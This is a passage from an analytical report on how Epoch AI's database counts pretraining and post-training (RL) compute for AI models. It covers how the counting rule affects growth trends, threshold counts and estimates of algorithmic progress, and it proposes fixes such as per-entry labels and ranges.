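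Counting the teacher's compute would close this loophole but make totals harder to interpret. If a developer trains five small models with the same teacher, adding the teacher's full compute to each would count it five times. Dividing it among them would change the existing models' totals whenever the developer released another student. Listing the teacher separately and linking it to its students is more practical for a database, and Epoch AI already links fine-tuned models to their base models in a similar way.

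### The post-training field in Epoch AI's database

DataHub, a website that republishes public datasets, has a copy of Epoch AI's database. DataHub's *All AI Models* lists fields for fine-tuning compute, total training compute, and "Post-training compute (FLOP)". Epoch AI's *Records* page, which explains the database's fields, describes the first two but not the third.

The extra field comes from Epoch AI's own file. In *CPSC 573 Final Project*, a University of Calgary student report, Malik (2026) counted the values in every column of that file. Of its 3,237 models, 1,379 had a value for total training compute, 259 for fine-tuning compute and one for post-training compute. Malik did not identify the model with the post-training value.

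DataHub describes the post-training field as covering fine-tuning and RL from human feedback, so it overlaps with the older fine-tuning field. This description may be DataHub's own, and Epoch AI could define the field differently. According to DataHub's *Epoch Data on AI Models*, the file of all models includes the post-training field, but the smaller files of notable and large-scale models do not. So someone who downloads only the notable models to draw a trend line wouldn't see it.

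The total should include post-training. In a note to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, Epoch AI describes its estimates as "an unweighted sum" of pretraining and post-training compute. This matches the definition on the *Records* page and makes the ambiguous wording on the *Estimation* page matter less. But the post-training field has only one value, so the data can't show whether the people filling in the database follow this definition consistently.

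Users of the data can easily misunderstand the total. Another project that uses Epoch AI's figures defines training compute in its *Data Dictionary* as the operations "performed during pretraining". This contradicts Epoch AI's definition, though it may accurately describe many of the entries.

If Epoch AI filled in the post-training field, users could apply either counting rule. The total would be the whole-pipeline figure, and subtracting post-training from it would give the pretraining-only figure. The central estimates for GPT-5 are 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total and 2 × 10²⁵ for post-training, which leaves 3 × 10²⁵ for pretraining and makes r 67 percent. A user who thought the total excluded post-training would add the two fields and get 7 × 10²⁵, which is 40 percent too high.

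If a user treats an empty post-training cell as zero and subtracts it from the total, all of the compute is counted as pretraining. Epoch AI's totals for Grok 3 and Grok 4, 4.6 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would then appear to show growth in pretraining, although xAI reported that the two models used the same amount of pretraining compute. The database could avoid this by using separate labels for "none" and "unknown".

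A single number would also hide a lot of uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's RL compute was between 10 and 200 percent of its pretraining compute, so lower and upper bounds would be more informative than the midpoint. The file already has fields for these bounds on total training compute, but Malik found only 26 lower bounds and 41 upper bounds.

Continued pretraining would ideally have its own field, because the r of a model like Composer 2 depends heavily on which stage continued pretraining is assigned to. Malik also found a "Base model compute" column in the file of frontier models. If this column records the compute used to train the model the developer started from, subtracting it from the total would give the compute the developer added. That would be useful for models like Composer 2, but it wouldn't separate continued pretraining from RL.

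The database also needs a consistent rule for data that a model generates during its own training. Erben and colleagues suggest counting any computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts meet this test, as do the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. The researchers estimate that AlphaGo Zero used 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it. Epoch AI's later figure for the system apparently covers only the updates, so it would omit most of the compute that this rule counts. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, co-wrote the study.

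### Research compute outside the final run

Even a whole-pipeline figure covers only a small part of a developer's research compute. Denain and Wu extended their estimate for OpenAI to two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the training cost of models released about three months later, to allow for the delay between training and release.

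| Developer | Spending period | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The final runs include both pretraining and post-training. The rest of the money paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The share MiniMax spent on final runs is especially uncertain because it depends on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent. That figure is too low, because Denain and Wu removed the cost of training these models but could not remove the cost of the research behind them.

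Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

If a database added a proportional share of all research spending to each model, the cost per model would rise about fourfold for MiniMax, eightfold for Z.ai and tenfold for OpenAI. The increase in FLOP would probably be smaller, because experiments tend to have lower utilisation than final runs. Any such division would also be arbitrary, since one experiment can influence several later models.

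The European Commission's count of training compute excludes research that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans" but includes generating private synthetic data, which Denain and Wu treat as spending outside the final run. The total a developer declares under EU law could therefore be higher than an accurate whole-pipeline entry for the same model in Epoch AI's database.

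## 2020 to 2026: what each rule does to the long-run trend line

The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI fits the line to models in the top five by training compute and gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times a year. The fivefold estimate agrees with the 4 to 5 times a year that Epoch AI recommended in 2024.

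Little is known about the most recent part of the line. In September 2026 the largest known run was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have reached about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. The dashboard shows about 10,000-fold growth since 2020, which takes 5.7 years at fivefold a year, so the newest models in the fit probably date from around the end of 2025 or earlier.

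### What the underlying figures include

Epoch AI has published the figures behind an earlier trend line, which covers notable models of every kind from 2010 to September 2025. The regression on 428 models shows training compute growing by a factor of 4.7 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 5.2, although the headline figure is 4.4.

These figures use newer estimates for two models, which raise GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lower Grok 3 from 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶. Both now fit the hardware evidence. Grok 4's total is 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If both Grok models used the same amount of pretraining compute and Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning (RL) as Grok 3, then Grok 4 would have used 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining and 1.7 × 10²⁶ for RL. Its post-training ratio, r, would be 50 percent, which is higher than if RL and pretraining had used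 equal GPU-time and lower than if they had used equal FLOP.

The table also shows that Epoch AI does not apply one rule throughout. Some models appear both before and after post-training, so their entries can be compared.

| Before post-training | FLOP | After post-training | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | InstructGPT | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | EXAONE Deep 32B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
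| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | QwQ-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |

EXAONE Deep, QwQ and R1 are all reasoning models, but only R1's entry is clearly larger than its base model's. Allowing for rounding, QwQ's entry could include at most 3 percent for post-training. The 6 × 10²³ FLOP added for R1 matches Erdil's January 2025 estimate, which DeepSeek's later disclosure showed to be far too high. So R1's entry, the only one of the three that visibly counts RL, probably overstates RL compute many times over.

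The same table contains 36 language models released since 2020 that ranked in its top five at release, excluding fine-tuned versions of other models. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their training compute gives growth of 4.67 times a year, with a 90 percent interval of 4.1 to 5.4. Taking the RL out of Grok 3 and Grok 4 lowers the growth rate to 4.61. Restoring the older estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 instead lowers it to 4.56, so ordinary revisions to two entries affect the trend more than the counting rule does.

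The effect is small because few of these 36 models had a large RL stage. It would grow if most frontier models had one.

### How a rising post-training ratio changes the slope

Whole-pipeline compute is pretraining compute times (1 + r). Over T years, the growth rates under the two rules are therefore related by:

whole-pipeline growth = pretraining growth × [(1 + r at the end) / (1 + r at the start)]^(1/T)

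Suppose r rises from 1 to 100 percent in six years. The term in brackets is 2/1.01, or 1.98, and its sixth root, the annual multiplier, is 1.12. If pretraining compute grows fivefold a year, whole-pipeline compute grows 5.6-fold. If the same rise in r takes two years, the multiplier is the square root of 1.98, or 1.41, and whole-pipeline compute grows 7.0-fold a year. Once r stops changing, the multiplier is 1 and both series grow at the same rate, however large r is.

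The table gives whole-pipeline growth per year for other final values of r, again starting from 1 percent and with fivefold growth in pretraining.

| Final r | Rise takes six years | Rise takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1× | 5.2× |
| 30% | 5.2× | 5.7× |
| 100% | 5.6× | 7.0× |
| 300% | 6.3× | 10× |
| 570% | 6.9× | 13× |

The last two rows use the ratios for Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, which are poor guides to the frontier because Cursor started from another company's base model. Growth over the six years would exceed 6 times a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval, only if r reached about 200 percent across the frontier.

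A fitted line can hide a late acceleration in growth. Suppose models are spread evenly over six years and r stays at 1 percent for the first four, then rises to 100 percent over the last two. Whole-pipeline compute grows 7.0-fold a year at the end, but a single line fitted to all six years gives 5.5-fold a year, so the headline rate barely reflects the acceleration.

These calculations treat the fivefold rate as growth in pretraining. If Epoch AI's entries already included all post-training, whole-pipeline compute would have grown fivefold a year and pretraining only 4.5-fold, assuming r rose from 1 to 100 percent over six years. The entries mix the two rules, so the recorded rate should lie between the pretraining and whole-pipeline rates.

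At any moment, the logarithmic growth rate of total compute is the average of the logarithmic growth rates of pretraining and RL compute, weighted by their shares of the total. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, the middle of Epoch AI's range, it grows a thousandfold a year. If pretraining compute grows fivefold a year, the total grows at a rate of 5.3 times a year when r is 1 percent, 8.1 times when r is 10 percent, and 71 times when r is 100 percent.

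No developer could keep that up for long. The *Trends in AI* dashboard shows that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even if the compute used in the largest runs grew only fivefold a year, their share of new chips would double each year, assuming the runs stayed the same length.

### False jumps

Changing the counting rule partway through a series creates a jump that does not reflect any change in training. In this example, pretraining compute grows fivefold a year from a value of 1 in 2023, and r rises to 50 percent by 2025 and stays there. The joined series uses pretraining-only figures through 2025 and a whole-pipeline figure for 2026.

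| Year | r | Pretraining only | Whole pipeline | Joined series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1% | 1 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 2024 | 10% | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 2025 | 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 2026 | 50% | 125 | 187.5 | 187.5 |

The joined series grows 7.5-fold in 2026, although compute grew fivefold that year under either rule. It also does not show the acceleration in 2025, when whole-pipeline compute grew 6.8-fold. An analyst who relied on it would conclude that growth in training compute accelerated in 2026 instead of 2025.

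If training compute grows fivefold a year, switching to whole-pipeline figures looks like three weeks of extra progress when r is 10 percent, 5.2 months when r is 100 percent, and 14 months for a model with Composer 2.5's ratio.

In principle, a regression can test for such jumps. When Epoch AI compared Chinese and other language models using data from January 2025, it tried fits with and without a change of slope and with and without a sudden jump. It required at least ten models on each side of any break and rejected downward jumps as implausible for frontier compute.

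That test would not work on the recent data. Only four of the 36 top-five models (Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok 4) came out after August 2024. A doubling caused by a new rule would be hard to tell apart from four unusually large training runs. Rejecting downward jumps could also hide a switch back to pretraining-only figures.

In the same analysis, the slope also depends on ordinary statistical choices. For models developed outside China, the preferred fit gave growth of 4.8 times a year. Using only the largest model at each date gave 4.2 since late 2021, and allowing a break in late 2019 gave 4.3 or 4.4. The highest of these rates is 1.14 times the lowest, which is about the same as the effect of r rising to 100 percent over six years.

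### Frontier models with no figure

Models with no compute estimate are a more serious problem, because Epoch AI removes them before fitting a trend. The published data behind the 2010 to 2025 line have no entries for o1, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best-known models of the period. Epoch AI also leaves models without estimates off its interactive charts, so readers can't see how many are missing.

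Compute figures were already missing for some models released in 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable base models from that year, 44 of which had known training compute. Coverage had improved since 2010, with the number of models with known compute growing 18 percent a year and the total growing 12 percent. But an estimate for an average notable model doesn't help much with a top-five trend if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose nothing about their largest models.

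The stalled record is probably an example. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to the *Trends in AI* dashboard. At 40 percent utilisation, it could perform Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. Some developer has very likely passed Grok 4, perhaps OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra, but Grok 4 still holds the record because no higher figure has been published.

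Omitting a model can also change which other models are selected. In August 2025, the fifth-largest model in Epoch AI's data was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-5 would tie for fifth under the whole-pipeline rule, with a central estimate of 5.0 × 10²⁵, but would miss the top five under the pretraining-only rule, with an estimate of 3.0 × 10²⁵. However, Epoch AI had earlier given Claude Opus 4 a speculative figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶. If Claude Opus 4 were included at that figure, GPT-5 would miss the top five under both rules.

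A few missing models could change the growth rate in the fit to 36 models. Adding o3 at 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ lowers it from 4.67 to 4.57 times a year. Adding only GPT-6 Astra gives 4.47 if it used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 4.78 if it used 2 × 10²⁷. Those amounts would take about 35 and 230 days on 100,000 of its chips at 40 percent utilisation. The uncertainty about this one model's compute changes the slope about five times as much as the RL compute in Grok 3 and Grok 4 does.

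### The largest models and the best models

Readers often use the trend in training compute to gauge AI progress, which made more sense when the largest models were also the most capable. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years since GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied the compute of the largest models by 56 over the same period.

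Some of the largest models performed poorly for their size. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used several times as much compute as GPT-5, but the same article reported that reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suggested that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result" with money instead of better algorithms.

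A trend line for the best models would therefore be much flatter, and the counting rule would affect it much more. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 about 2.4 years later. Pretraining compute grew 16 percent a year, from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 to 3.0 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Using GPT-5's whole-pipeline total of 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead raises the growth rate to 44 percent a year.

The rule has the same multiplying effect here as on a steep trend. But when pretraining compute hardly grows, RL can account for most of the growth.

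### RL compute that looks like algorithmic progress

Researchers often divide gains in AI capability into those that come from using more compute and the rest, which they attribute to better methods and call algorithmic progress. If a database leaves out RL compute, researchers who use it will count the gains from that compute as algorithmic progress.

Epoch AI measured how large those gains were for early reasoning models. For a family of models such as OpenAI's GPT series, it fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute. It then used the curve to find the pretraining compute that would have produced a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute of the corresponding non-reasoning model. This ratio is the compute-equivalent gain.

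The gain from GPT-4o to o1 on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, was about nine times. Estimates across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models had most likely used less than 20 percent more training compute than the ordinary ones.

The next table shows how each rule would divide a tenfold gain between compute and algorithms. The ordinary model's post-training compute is small enough to ignore.

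| What the database records | Growth in recorded compute | Left over as algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.0× | 10× |
| Whole pipeline, r = 20% | 1.2× | 8.3× |
| Whole pipeline, r = 100% | 2.0× | 5.0× |
| Whole pipeline, r = 570% | 6.7× | 1.5× |

For models like o1, the choice of rule makes little difference, and calling the gain algorithmic progress is mostly right, because a new method produced a large improvement from a small amount of compute. For a model with an r of 100 percent, pretraining-only records would double the apparent algorithmic progress. If r rose from 1 to 100 percent over two years, these records would make algorithmic progress look 1.4 times faster in each of those years.

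Even a complete compute total can't show whether RL operations are worth as much as pretraining operations. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical, because Epoch AI measured gains only in models with much smaller RL stages.

Neither rule covers the compute that reasoning models use to answer questions. Epoch AI tried to separate the effect of this compute from the effect of training, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. It compared both modes with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the same model with some reasoning training. Training and extended thinking contributed about equally to the gain, so each would account for a factor of about 3 in a tenfold gain. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet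 even without extended thinking.

The tenfold figure is rough for other reasons too, such as the doubt about o3's base model. Epoch AI also left out improvements in pretraining methods, which it thought could make the estimate too low. It couldn't make a clean comparison for DeepSeek, because DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on outputs of an earlier version of R1.

The gain also depends on the benchmark. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and a test in which models guess where a photograph was taken showed very little. Algorithmic progress would therefore appear to jump much more in late 2024 if measured with mathematics problems than with the photograph test.

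Broader measures do show faster progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Without a record of RL compute, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from extra training and how much from better methods or longer answers.

### Imputed figures

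Benchmark imputation has the opposite effect, because it counts algorithmic progress as compute. If a model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reasoning training raised its benchmark scores as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, imputation would give 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than Epoch AI's latest figure for Grok 3.

Epoch AI avoids this for reasoning models, but better methods also raise other models' scores, so the problem gets worse with time. Epoch AI left Gemini 2.0 Pro without a compute figure because Google had released it later than the models whose compute Epoch AI had imputed, so its scores would probably have suggested too much compute.

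For some models, anyone fitting a trend line must either use a biased figure or leave the model out. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries. Eight of them, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure, and seven of the other 25 have figures that came from benchmark scores alone. In the January 2025 comparison of Chinese and other models, Epoch AI added 11 imputed estimates and found that they didn't noticeably change the trend. Most of the large RL runs came later, so this is only weak evidence that such estimates wouldn't change the trend in later data.

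Imputed figures can also make an analysis circular. If researchers impute compute from benchmark scores and then plot scores against compute, the points will fall near the curve used for the imputation. Epoch AI therefore tells users to exclude imputed figures from studies of compute and benchmark performance, and provides a field that identifies them. Users can keep these figures in a compute trend line, but the line will then partly reflect how fast benchmark scores have risen.

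### Counts of models above a threshold

The number of models above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP depends on the counting rule only if some models fall just below the threshold. In the published trend data, no model from 2025 lies between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so adding an r of 100 percent would not push any 2025 model over 10²⁵. If their entries cover only pretraining, three models would cross with a higher r: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 104 percent, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at 108 percent and Zhipu AI's GLM 4.5 at 127 percent.

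Eleven older entries are in that range, including PaLM 2 and Llama 3-70B. They date from 2023 and 2024, when post-training was usually a very small share of training compute, so the rule should leave them below the threshold.

Only three models in the data exceed 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 could also exceed it under the whole-pipeline rule, but not under the pretraining-only rule. If its pretraining used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, r would have to be 233 percent for the total to reach 10²⁶, which is just above the range Epoch AI considered. If pretraining used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, r would have to be 100 percent.

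The effect on future counts could be larger. Epoch AI's May 2025 threshold study projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by the start of 2030. Its central scenario assumed the largest run would grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, if counting RL doubled every model's compute, each threshold would be reached about 5.4 months earlier. Because the projected count roughly doubles each year after 2027, this would raise the 2027 count from 30 to about 41. With an r of 20 percent, it would be 33.

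Other uncertainties are bigger. For the start of 2027, the study's conservative scenario gave about 10 models and its aggressive scenario about 80. Its count covered only notable models, and of at least 324 models probably above 10²³ FLOP, only 156 qualified as notable. For 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI listed 33 models in mid-2025 and couldn't confidently rule out another 22 that were probably below the threshold.

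The study also counted DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, because R1 did not involve a new pretraining run. That made sense when post-training was small, but it makes less sense for a model like Composer 2.5 if most of its compute came after the base model was finished. But if post-trained versions counted separately whenever their total compute exceeded a threshold, one large base model could produce dozens of entries.

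### Ways to keep the series comparable

The clearest solution would be to publish two trend lines, one for pretraining and one for the whole pipeline. The post-training field that DataHub lists, almost empty in early 2026, could hold the necessary figures. Researchers could fill in many of the missing values for open models with detailed reports, but they would have to guess r for closed models, and the gap between the two lines would then reflect their guesses more than any measurement.

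A simpler option would be for Epoch AI to mark on its charts the date when the meaning of the figures changed, so that readers would not compare growth across that date. In May 2026, Epoch AI's documentation changelog had three entries, the latest from July 2025, and none mentioned a change in how the database counts post-training.

But no single date would suit every developer. R1's own post-training took about 1.5 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining in January 2025, while Grok 4's RL may have used half as much compute as its pretraining in July 2025. A label on each entry would work better. The database already has a field for how Epoch AI estimated compute, and a similar field could show whether the figure covers pretraining only, the whole pipeline or an unknown mixture. Users could then fit separate lines to the first two groups. Labeling entries would take little new research,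 because the existing notes often explain what an estimate is based on.

Ranges would help most with models missing from the trend line. An entry for GPT-5 could run from 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the low estimate for pretraining, to 1.5 × 10²⁶, the high estimate for the whole pipeline. Epoch AI could also list o1 and o3 as above 10²⁵ FLOP without choosing an exact value. Statisticians have regression methods for such "censored" data, in which some values are known only to lie above or below a limit. The trend line would have a wider uncertainty interval, but it would include some of the most important models that are now left out.

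The last option is to track developers' spending on compute instead of individual models. This avoids dividing training into stages, and it includes failed runs, experiments and helper models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

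Spending must be adjusted for falling prices before it can be compared with FLOP. The *Trends in AI* dashboard estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Applying that rate to the spending figures gives growth in computing power of about 6.0 times a year for Anthropic and 4.5 times for OpenAI. Both are close to the fivefold trend in training compute, but they also include the computing power used to serve customers.

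Epoch AI has separated research compute from other compute for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Even research spending is a poor substitute for training compute, since Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up between 10 and 23 percent of research spending at the three companies they studied. If a developer moved money from experiments into RL for a released model, the model's training compute would rise but the developer's research spending would stay the same.

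Estimates of how many chips each developer uses would avoid the problem of prices. In September 2026, Epoch AI published such estimates for five leading developers. It estimated that Google DeepMind used the equivalent of about 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Epoch AI didn't know how Google divided its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses. The high estimate is 2.5 times the low one, a larger difference than the two counting rules produce for a model with an r of 100 percent.
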